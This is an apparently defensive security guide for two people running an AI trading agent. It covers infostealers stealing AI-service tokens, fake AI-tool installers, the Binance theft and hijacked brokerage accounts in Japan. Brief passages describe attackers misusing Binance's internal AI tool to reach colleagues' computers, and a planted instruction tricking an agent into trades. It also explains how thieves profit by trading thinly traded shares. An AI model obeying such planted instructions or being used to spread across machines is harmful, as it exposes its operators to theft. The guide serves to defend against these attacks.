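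Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released free on Telegram on 2 August. The data contained 24 working API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 computers. Session tokens were much more common. About 7% of the computers had tokens for Anthropic's services, 561 in total, and 164 of these had not expired. Okta also says most of the computers had AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google's tokens, which cover all of Google's services. Sellers may keep their best data for paying customers, so the free sample could understate the number of working keys.

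IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports similar findings. Amazon cloud credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets that Wiz examined, and credentials for AI platforms only about 5%. Wiz also found infostealers in fake game files. It believes attackers target developers' personal computers because these often have weaker protection than work machines.

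Stronger logins may make saved sessions more attractive to thieves. Boyton and Sancho's *From Stealers to Systems* finds that passkeys are lowering the resale value of stolen passwords. Session tokens are an obvious substitute. Encrypting the files that hold saved sessions offers limited protection. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption to further protect sensitive data in its browser, but malware developers quickly found ways around it, according to Okta. Encryption also does little if the key is stored next to the file, or if the application unlocks the file for any program the user runs.

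### Fake installers of AI tools

Many people install an infostealer themselves, thinking it is something else. On 24 April 2026, within hours of DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, an attacker created a fake DeepSeek project on GitHub. The page displayed DeepSeek's logo and the model's real test scores, but its two "installers" delivered Vidar, a widely used infostealer. Microsoft found that the attacker set up the project in about 45 minutes and that the first known victim downloaded the malware roughly four hours later.

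Search engines led people to the fake. DeepSeek had not published an official V4 project on GitHub, so four days later a GitHub search for "DeepSeek V4 install" returned only the attacker's project. In searches for the model's files, Bing ranked the fake above the official page on another site, and three of Google's top four results were the fake and two copies of it. The attacker had also added a file aimed at AI-assisted search, so asking a chatbot for the download might not have been any safer.

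A careful visitor could have noticed that the project contained no model code, that one account had made all nine changes in a single burst, and that the page and its settings listed different licences. But the project also had 91 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, some of which the attacker may have faked. The attacker replaced the files at least twice in three days, which would have made them harder for security software to recognise.

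A valid signature does not prove that an installer is safe either. On 13 March, attackers targeted more than 66,000 devices with a fake AI video plugin signed with a certificate they had fraudulently obtained from Microsoft. The malware hid its purpose from automated scanners by doing nothing suspicious until the user clicked "Continue".

EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) describes how attackers placed fake download pages for two AI coding tools above the real ones in search results. Ines and Jonas should therefore not install anything from a search result. They should go to the software maker's website, using an address they have saved or checked, and follow its download link.

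### How attackers reached Binance's wallets

A fake installer was also the first known step in the theft of about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length from the incident report Binance published on 3 November.

In June, an engineer who deployed software for Binance's wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. He clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced his computer and rotated the related credentials. By then the attackers had learned his job and who his colleagues were.

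In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a company's project director wrote to him on a genuine recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not exist and that the engineer went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. One interviewer shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust.

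Near the end of another interview, the attackers told him to download a coding test onto his work computer. While he was setting up the test, malicious code ran and replaced part of a genuine programming tool. The computer's security software did not detect the malicious code.

On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more machines, one belonging to a software engineer on the wallet team and the other to the engineer they had tricked in June. On the second machine, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers on Binance's systems.

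On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged in to the wallet software engineer's computer. They used the stolen token to deploy a container and ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from the wallets. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, they took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They also took bitcoin and several other currencies.

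As at Bybit, the attackers got the normal signing system to authorise the theft. They do not seem to have copied the wallets' private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said the company had found no evidence that the keys had leaked.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance promised to cover customers' losses and announced on 26 November that withdrawals had resumed, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

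Nearly all of these details come from Binance, which has an interest in making the attack sound hard to stop. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026), Binance called its report preliminary and promised an independent review. Binance is also withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them.

### What the June clean-up achieved

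Binance's response in June probably delayed the theft by months. The attackers apparently could not use the credentials they had copied, and needed another four months to get back to the wallet team. If Binance had deleted the malware and done nothing else, the attackers might have reached the wallet systems that summer.

However, Binance could not revoke what the attackers had learned. They knew which engineer deployed the wallet software and who worked with him, which probably helped them choose their two targets on 20 October. This information may have mattered less in September, because the second engineer's job profile already showed that he worked at Binance.

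The clean-up also left the first engineer with much the same access. Binance had rotated his credentials, so the token that the attackers found in October was presumably a new one for the same work. Replacing the token and the laptop did not make the token harder to steal. After the June infection, Binance could have moved deployments off his laptop or required a second person to approve them.

### Whether the AI tool was the main weakness

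Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new part of the Binance attack was the use of the company's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the rest as classic methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. Most experts have asked what attackers can do with AI models, but Segal thinks too few have considered the AI tools that companies already run.

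Others blame inadequate controls on work computers. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, argues that companies should expect employees to attend job interviews during working hours. He says they should therefore control what a work laptop can download and run, and what its user is allowed to do.

Workbrew's *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026) identifies employees' freedom to install their own software as one of the root causes. Workbrew sells a service that manages such installations, and its remedy addresses only part of the attack. An approved copy of Homebrew could have prevented the June infection, which Binance caught anyway, but it would not necessarily have stopped the coding test, because developers often run unfamiliar code as part of their work.

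Segal and Reguly do not really contradict each other, since one describes what was new and the other what Binance should have controlled. For a company deciding what to fix first, the ordinary controls look more important. If the second engineer had run the test on a separate machine, the attackers would not have taken over his work computer. If the first engineer's laptop had held no deployment token, taking it over would have been much less useful to them. Restricting the AI tool would have blocked the route they took on 20 October, but they might have found another, such as sending a malicious file from the second engineer's chat account.

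The AI tool still matters because it helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how. Such a tool might, for example, have permission to run commands on employees' computers, or it might give everyone code to run. Either way, someone who controls one employee's computer could misuse the tool to attack colleagues.

### The protections and their costs

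Several measures would make this kind of attack harder:

| Measure | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or user account for the agent | Laptop malware that reads the agent's keys | Another machine or account to maintain |
| No production tokens on laptops | Laptop malware that changes the live system | Slower repairs in an emergency |
| Approved software only | Most fake installers | Delays when someone needs a new tool |
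| Interview tasks kept off work devices | Malicious coding tests | A little set-up time |
| Device-bound tokens | Use of a copied token on another computer | Few services support them |
| Access limits on internal AI tools | Attacks from one employee's computer on others | A less useful tool |

A **separate user account** is the cheapest way to keep an agent's keys away from an infostealer, because programs in Jonas's everyday account normally cannot read another account's private files. This protection fails if the malware gets administrator rights, perhaps because Jonas enters his password when a fake installer asks for it. A separate machine is safer, as long as Jonas's laptop doesn't hold a login key for it that malware can copy.

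A **production token** gives access to the live system that customers or money depend on. Engineers don't need one on their laptops if the release pipeline deploys the software after a second person approves it. They may still need an emergency credential for when the pipeline breaks. That credential should be on a hardware device in a locked drawer, and the whole team should get an alert when someone uses it.

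A list of **approved software** should name particular programs. A rule that accepted anything with a valid signature would have allowed the fake video plugin. Even a strict list has a gap, because it will probably include Python or a similar tool, and a malicious coding test can be an ordinary Python program. Reguly acknowledges that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work.

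**Interview tasks** are hard to screen because a genuine coding test also involves downloading and running code. Segal thinks anyone who claims to have a reliable way to recognise a fake test is guessing. He recommends running the test on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the candidate deletes afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack", but that is true only if the candidate does not share folders with the virtual machine or log in to important accounts on it.

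An employee who suspects that a test was malicious may also keep quiet, because reporting it would mean admitting to a job search. Segal does not know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. An early report can be valuable because a theft may come weeks after the test. The coding test reached Binance in September, and the theft took place on 29 October.

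**Device-bound tokens** protect against copied sessions. With Device-Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a private key that stays on the computer. The website issues a short-lived session token, and to get a new one, the browser must prove that it has the key. A thief who copies the token to a different computer cannot renew it. Some browsers already support this method, including the version of Chrome for Windows released in March 2026, but Okta notes that each website has to add support too. A similar method for other programs, called proof of possession, makes them prove that they hold a private key when they use an access token.

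These methods do not stop an attacker who works from the victim's own computer. At Binance, the attackers took a token from one engineer's computer and used it from another engineer's. Binding the token to the first computer would probably have blocked that, but the attackers also controlled the first computer and could have tried again from there.

An **internal AI tool** should have no more access than the employee using it, and it should need the consent of a computer's owner before running anything there. Without these limits, an attacker who took control of the tool could infect every computer in the company at once. The limits also prevent support staff from using the tool to repair all the computers together, which would save them a lot of work.

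### Signs that someone has stolen credentials

An infostealer may cause no visible problem on the computer, so the first sign is often a change in one of the owner's accounts. Okta mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Some AI providers respond to suspected theft by logging the customer out and removing the payment card, which the customer can easily mistake for a technical fault.

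Ines and Jonas should investigate if they notice any of the following:

- model use or spending while the agent was idle
- an unexpected logout, or a payment card missing from an account
- a session, key or conversation that neither of them started
- a change to the agent's program that neither of them made
- a security warning on a laptop, even if the software says it has removed the malware
- any use of a decoy key that they have left on a laptop.

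A login from a familiar place may still be a thief's, since thieves can disguise their location, as the BigBear phishing service did. A thief may also wait before using or selling a token, so the absence of these signs is only weak evidence that no token was stolen.

In a company, an unexpected deployment is another warning sign. If all of Binance's times are in UTC, an alert about the new container could have warned staff between nine minutes and almost three hours before the first transfer, depending on when the attackers deployed the container. Nine minutes would have been enough only if someone could have stopped the signing service immediately.

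Anyone who suspects an infostealer should stop using the computer and use a clean one to revoke the credentials stored on it, in the same order as after any other break-in. Rubín warns that changing the browser's saved passwords is no longer enough. The owner also has to end sessions with AI services, replace any keys in the tool server settings, and check saved conversations, which may contain a pasted password. The owner can easily replace that password but cannot undo the theft of research or source code in the same conversation.

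### Setting up the two laptops

Ines and Jonas can make most of these changes in an afternoon:

1. Search both laptops for the agent's keys and delete them, including those in old test files and AI tool settings. If they need a model key for testing, they should create a separate one with a $10 cap.
2. Create new login keys for the server on the security keys they already own, so that each login requires a touch, and remove the old ones from the server. Malware cannot copy the new keys, though it might misuse a connection that is already open.
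3. Use an everyday account without administrator rights. They should also keep a short list of approved programs with their download addresses, and ask each other before adding one.
4. Set their AI coding tools to keep tokens in the operating system's protected store and to delete old conversations, where the tools offer these options.
5. Sign out of the brokerage and the server company's website after each use. A separate browser profile is not a substitute, because one of the infostealers that Okta examined had taken ChatGPT session data from a victim's third profile.
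6. Run coding tests and other unfamiliar programs on a disposable virtual machine, and agree not to blame each other for reporting a mistake.

The agent is also an internal AI tool, so it should not be able to log in to either operator's laptop. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the rented server could use the agent to get into both.

If Jonas installs a fake AI tool after they have made these changes, the thief gets the $10 test key and whatever sessions are open in his browser, but not the brokerage token or the gateway's master key. If one of those sessions is for the code-hosting site, however, the thief could still reach the server's keys by changing the agent's program. Ines and Jonas should therefore have the server accept only changes they have both approved, and make sure neither account can switch off that rule alone.

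## Protecting the brokerage account an agent trades through

A thief could cost Ines and Jonas the most through their brokerage account. They can reduce the risk by giving the agent a token that cannot withdraw money, but much of it would remain, because thieves in Japan have exploited thousands of brokerage accounts by trading shares in them.

### The owner's login and the agent's trading key

Someone can get into the account with either the login Jonas uses on the brokerage's website or the agent's trading key. "Trading key" here means any credential that lets a program place orders, such as the access token on the rented server.

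Jonas's passkey protects logins to the website, but it doesn't stop someone from using a copied trading key. That requires no new login, so it won't trigger a login alert.

A thief who gets in through the website can usually do more, such as adding a bank account for withdrawals or creating another trading key. That key may keep working after Jonas changes his password.

### How a thief profits without withdrawing anything

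Suppose a thief has copied the agent's trading key, which cannot withdraw money. The thief also owns 10,000 shares in a tiny company and offers them for sale at $3 each through an account at another brokerage. The shares are worth about $1 each, and hardly anyone else trades them.

The thief uses the stolen key to sell $30,000 of Ines and Jonas's ordinary shares, then orders 10,000 of the tiny company's shares at up to $3 each. The exchange matches this order with the thief's own offer. Ines and Jonas have paid $30,000 for shares worth $10,000, a loss of $20,000. The thief has the $30,000 in another account and can withdraw it.

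The exchange fills cheaper offers first, so the thief needs a share with few other sellers. A thief who already owns a share can also push up its price by making many hijacked accounts buy it, and then sell at the higher price. A hijacked account can also sell the thief a rarely traded share for far less than it is worth.

In the example, the victims lose two-thirds of whatever the thief spends. If the thief could charge only $1.20 for a $1 share, the victims would lose one-sixth. Limits on how much the agent may spend and what it may buy therefore both reduce the damage.

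A daily loss limit is less dependable. Right after the trade, the tiny company's latest share price is $3, so the account still appears to hold $30,000 worth of shares. A limit based on that price would not stop the agent until the price fell, and by then the thief would have the money.

### The 3Commas keys of 2022

Thieves used trading keys in this way in October 2022. 3Commas ran automated trading programs on its customers' accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Each customer created a key at an exchange, usually one that could not withdraw funds, and gave it to 3Commas. The thieves used some of these keys to trade DMG, a thinly traded coin, through victims' accounts at the exchange FTX.

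3Commas blamed phishing and denied that its systems had been breached. On 28 December, an anonymous person published about 10,000 keys and claimed to have about 100,000. The chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, then confirmed that the data was genuine, and the company asked exchanges to revoke the keys connected to 3Commas. Customers who had believed the phishing explanation had a reason to leave their keys active for another two months.

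MFA on the exchange login did not protect customers whose API keys had leaked. Restricting each key to the IP addresses of 3Commas' servers would have protected them better, unless the thief was sending orders from those servers.

### Japan's hijacked accounts

The thefts in Japan mostly began with the owner's login and did not depend on AI agents. In June 2025 the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which regulates Japan's brokers, counted 5,958 unauthorised transactions between January and May, worth about ¥524 billion. By July 2026 it had raised the count for those months to 6,505, worth about ¥556 billion (roughly $3.7 billion), according to its *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026).

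In these figures, a "transaction" is an intrusion that led to trading, however many orders the thief placed. The value adds together sales and purchases, so the same money is often counted twice. In the example above, the thief's $30,000 sale and $30,000 purchase would add $60,000 to the total, three times the victims' loss. The FSA warns that the amounts do not match what customers lost.

The trading was much like the example. In most cases the thieves sold the victim's shares and used the money to buy shares in small companies, which stayed in the account, according to the FSA in Infosecurity Magazine's *Japanese Account Hijackers Make $2bn+ of Illegal Trades*. Kirui (2025), in *Japan’s Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May*, adds that the thieves typically bought rarely traded stocks they already held. The Japan Times also reports suspicions that they were manipulating share prices.

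The number of brokers with unauthorised trades rose from 10 in April 2025 to 16 in May. Kirui reports that the regulator thought the attackers were moving from large brokers to smaller ones, which may have had weaker security.

Many victims had a second factor. The news site 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件 前月の3件から急増、売却額は約48億円* (2026) describes an attack that the Japan Securities Dealers Association (JSDA), the brokers' industry body, calls real-time phishing. The thief immediately uses the victim's one-time code on the real site, as in other relayed logins.

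### Fake notices about compulsory passkeys

Japan's brokers have since begun to require passkeys, and thieves have used this as a pretext for more phishing. On 17 November 2026, Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing warned of a rise in emails impersonating brokers. INTERNET Watch's *証券会社をかたるフィッシングに注意、「パスワード流出」や「パスキー設定要請」を装う手口も！* (2026) names Matsui, Monex and SBI among those impersonated. Some emails claimed that the customer's password had leaked, and others asked the customer to set up a passkey.

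FORSMILE's *【証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら】* (2026) lists more of the subject lines, including some announcing that the broker had brought forward its passkey deadline and one warning about fake emails. Customers cannot safely dismiss every such notice, because real brokers were sending them too, and the council notes that phishers often copy genuine emails.

Jonas should treat a passkey notice like a key-rotation request and look for it on the brokerage's real website. If he has already entered his password on a fake site, he should contact the brokerage at once and change the password from the real site.

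### From optional codes to required passkeys

At first, brokers relied largely on ordinary MFA. Dozens of them decided in spring 2025 to require it, but it was still optional for some customers that autumn. In remarks published by Mondo Visione in September, a Japanese minister urged investors to adopt the MFA their brokers already offered.

The FSA wanted stronger protection than one-time codes, which real-time phishing defeats. In July 2025 it published draft guidelines for comment and asked brokers to make phishing-resistant MFA compulsory, in principle, by the end of June 2026. The final guidelines took effect on 15 October 2025, according to the FSA's *Main Topics Raised by the Financial Services Agency*, notes from a meeting with the JSDA. The FSA also asked brokers to move faster, because hijackings had risen again that month.

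In April 2026 the FSA accepted that brokers could make exceptions for customers who had unavoidable reasons to use another form of MFA, but it asked brokers to protect those customers with better detection of suspicious activity and extra checks. Some brokers' own deadlines may also have allowed weaker methods. FX News Group's *IG Japan to make 2FA mandatory* reports that IG Japan would refuse logins without two-factor authentication from June 2026, but two-factor authentication can mean a code that a thief can relay.

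The guidelines give logging in, withdrawing money and changing the bank account for withdrawals as examples of actions that need phishing-resistant MFA, but not placing an order. A broker could therefore require a passkey for the first three and still accept an order from a program with a stolen trading key.

In its 2025 replies to public comments, *コメントの概要及びコメントに対する金融庁の考え方*, the FSA says that a service which only displays account information does not automatically need phishing-resistant MFA. The service must be technically unable to trade or withdraw, so it is not enough that the customer never uses those functions. The same test is useful for an agent that only writes summaries. If its credential could place an order, Ines and Jonas should protect it like a trading key, even if they never intend the agent to trade.

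### What the monthly figures show about the new rules

The table gives the number of intrusions that led to trading each month, from the FSA's counts published in July and November 2026:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 69 | 146 |
| February | 34 | 171 |
| March | 935 | 121 |
| April | 3,033 | 101 |
| May | 2,440 | 106 |
| June | 920 | 104 |
| July | 929 | 5 |
| August | 654 | 25 |
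| September | 195 | 3 |
| October | 375 | 139 |
| November | 157 | |
| December | 116 | |

The new guidelines cannot explain the first large fall, because the count dropped by 92% between May and September 2025, before they took effect. Ordinary MFA probably helped, but other things changed at about the same time. Rakuten Securities, for example, stopped accepting buy orders for hundreds of Chinese stocks, which would have made the thieves' usual trades harder. Customers had also seen months of warnings, and some thieves may have moved on to other targets.

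The second fall fits the passkey deadline much better. Cases dropped from 104 in June 2026 to five in July, the first month after the deadline, and stayed low for two more months. This is the best evidence in the table that the new logins helped, but it is only a comparison over time. Police action against phishing services could also have contributed. Japan's police and Microsoft have disrupted YAM Store, a market for phishing tools aimed at the country.

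Then cases rose to 139 in October, more than in any of the three months before the deadline but less than 5% of the April 2025 peak. The FSA has not said how many of the 139 accounts used a passkey, so the increase does not show that passkeys failed. The victims might have been customers with a weaker alternative, or the thieves might have stolen sessions from infected computers. The FSA reported unauthorised trades at ten brokers, up from three in September, so a fault at a single broker is unlikely to explain the whole increase. According to 日本時事新聞, the FSA did not name the brokers or give a reason for the increase.

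The share of intrusions that led to trading also rose, from 7% in September (three of 43) to 83% in October (139 of 168). Perhaps brokers had been stopping thieves between the login and the first order, and the thieves found a way around these checks. The figures are equally consistent with a different, better-prepared group of thieves.

Monex found no unauthorised trades linked to one of that autumn's two data leaks, though both might seem like explanations. FinWave Japan's *マネックス証券、委託先システムへの不正アクセスで最大113万件のメールアドレス漏えいのおそれ* (2026) reports that this leak may have exposed up to 1.13 million email addresses from a system that a contractor ran for Monex. The contractor detected the intrusion on 18 October.

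The other leak, from a test system at Rakuten Securities, may have exposed login IDs for up to 11.25 million accounts, and addresses and bank details for up to 4.47 million, according to 日本時事新聞's *楽天証券に不正アクセス、ログインID最大1125万口座分が漏えいの恐れ 447万口座は住所や出金先も* (2026). Such details could make a phishing email more convincing, but the timing alone does not connect either leak to October's thefts.

The latest figures are also provisional. The FSA later raised its first count for August 2025 from 562 cases to 654, and for September 2025 from 156 to 195. Similar revisions, of 16% to 25%, would bring October 2026 to between about 160 and 175 cases. They would hardly change July's five, so late reporting is unlikely to explain the summer fall.

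To measure what passkeys achieved, the FSA would need to publish how many customers use each login method and how many of their accounts were hijacked. A count of thefts that began with a trading key would also help, because a fall in stolen logins would not show whether those keys had become safer.

### How brokers connect AI agents

Brokers that officially support AI agents handle trading keys in different ways. Alpaca, a US broker, released its own MCP tool server in 2025. The user creates a key and a secret on Alpaca's website and puts both in the tool server's settings. The server starts in a practice account with imaginary money, and trading with real money requires a different key. To cut off the agent, the user replaces the key on the website. This setup is simple, but infostealers search tool server settings, so a thief might copy the key.

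Zerodha, a large Indian broker, launched a tool server the same year and runs it on its own computers. The user logs in on Zerodha's page, so the agent never handles the password. At launch, this hosted version let agents read an account's holdings but not place orders. Each login to Zerodha's trading interface expires early the next morning, so a stolen token works for less than a day, but someone has to log in again every trading day.

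India's securities regulator has rules for automated trading by ordinary investors, which apply to all brokers from April 2026. Brokers must require two-factor login and protect each customer's trading key by linking it to a fixed network address.

Before choosing a broker, Ines and Jonas should find out whether they can create a trading key that doesn't allow withdrawals or borrowing, whether the broker can enforce limits itself, and what happens to open orders when they revoke the key. A broker may support agents and still lack some of these controls.

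### What each limit would do to the thief

The table applies each limit separately to the example of the thief who sells $1 shares for $3. With no limit, the thief takes $20,000 from the $50,000 account.

| Limit | Loss in the example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals | $20,000 | The whole scheme |
| Separate account holding $10,000 | About $6,700 | A larger loss if the account can borrow |
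| Only shares in large companies | Close to zero | Bad trades in those shares |
| $2,000 for each order | $20,000, in 15 orders | Many small orders |
| $3,000 of purchases a day | $2,000 a day | A loss every day until someone notices |
| Orders only from the server's address | Zero from elsewhere | Orders sent from the server itself |

The list of permitted shares is the most effective limit in this example, because so many people trade the shares of large companies that someone else will nearly always offer them for less than the thief's inflated price. The thief could still trade back and forth and waste the account's money on fees and small price differences. That would annoy Ines and Jonas but earn the thief very little.

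Spending limits are a useful second defence in case the list contains a mistake. They work best on purchases, because an agent that could sell only $3,000 of shares a day would need more than three days to sell $10,000 of shares in a falling market. A higher limit on sales is reasonable if the list includes only large companies.

The brokerage should enforce these limits if it can. The next best place to enforce them is a credential broker on a separate machine, which must hold the only copy of the trading key.

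### Setting up the account

Ines and Jonas could set up the account as follows:

1. **Open a separate account for the agent.** They might put $10,000 in it and keep the other $40,000 in an account that the trading key cannot reach. They should switch off automatic transfers between the two, because a thief could otherwise spend the first $10,000 and wait for more. They should also switch off borrowing. If the account could borrow another $10,000, the thief in the example could cause a loss of about $13,300, more than the account held.
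2. **Create a key that can only trade.** It should not allow withdrawals, changes to account settings, short selling or options. Both accounts should require a passkey at login if the broker offers it.
3. **List the permitted shares.** Thirty large companies might be enough. Adding a company should need both people's approval, since a thief who could edit the list would simply add the tiny company.
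4. **Set the order and daily limits.** They could start with $1,000 for each order and $3,000 of purchases a day. A daily loss limit is still useful against mistakes by the agent, such as repeatedly buying high and selling low, even though a thief might get around it.
5. **Restrict the key to the server's address.** If the broker does not offer this, they should ask whether it can issue a token that expires every day.
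6. **Send alerts through a second channel.** Every order should produce a notification on both phones, not just an email.
7. **Test how to stop trading.** They should do this before the agent handles real money, and again every few months.

For the test, they could have the agent place a small order to buy a share well below its current price, so that the order stays open. They would then revoke the key, have the agent try a second order, and check that the broker refuses it and whether the first order is still open. Revoking a key may not cancel orders the broker has already accepted, so they need to know how to cancel those from the website or by phone.

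In a real theft, the account owner should first revoke the key, then cancel open orders, and then call the broker to freeze the account. They should also take screenshots of the orders. They should ask the broker before selling any shares the thief bought, because it may want to reverse the trades or restore the original holdings.

### Who bears the loss

Neither Japan nor the United States guarantees every victim a full refund. The FSA has pressed Japan's brokers to compensate customers, and in January 2026 it repeated a request for "sincere measures", but each broker largely decides the amount. In 2025, several large traditional brokers agreed to restore victims' original holdings, while the main online brokers generally offered half of the loss.

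In the United States, the federal rule that limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised bank transfers excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation protects customers when a brokerage fails, but it does not refund losses from a thief's bad trades at a brokerage that is still operating.

Victims have other grounds for a claim. If a broker transferred shares on an unauthorised person's order, state commercial law generally requires it to restore them. Whether the order was unauthorised can depend on the customer agreement and on how the thief got the credential. Some large US brokers also promise to reimburse losses from unauthorised activity, but they may refuse to pay if the customer shared login details or was slow to report the theft.

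An agent makes this harder to settle. If a thief copied the trading key, Ines and Jonas could argue that they never authorised the orders, but the broker might reply that they gave the key to a program and failed to protect it. Their claim would be weaker if a planted instruction had tricked the agent itself into buying the shares, because they had authorised that agent to trade. The agent's logs could help show which happened, so Ines and Jonas should keep a copy off the server.

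Before funding the account, the owner should ask the broker in writing whether its promise covers orders placed with a trading key. Unless the answer is clearly yes, the owner should deposit only what they can afford to lose.
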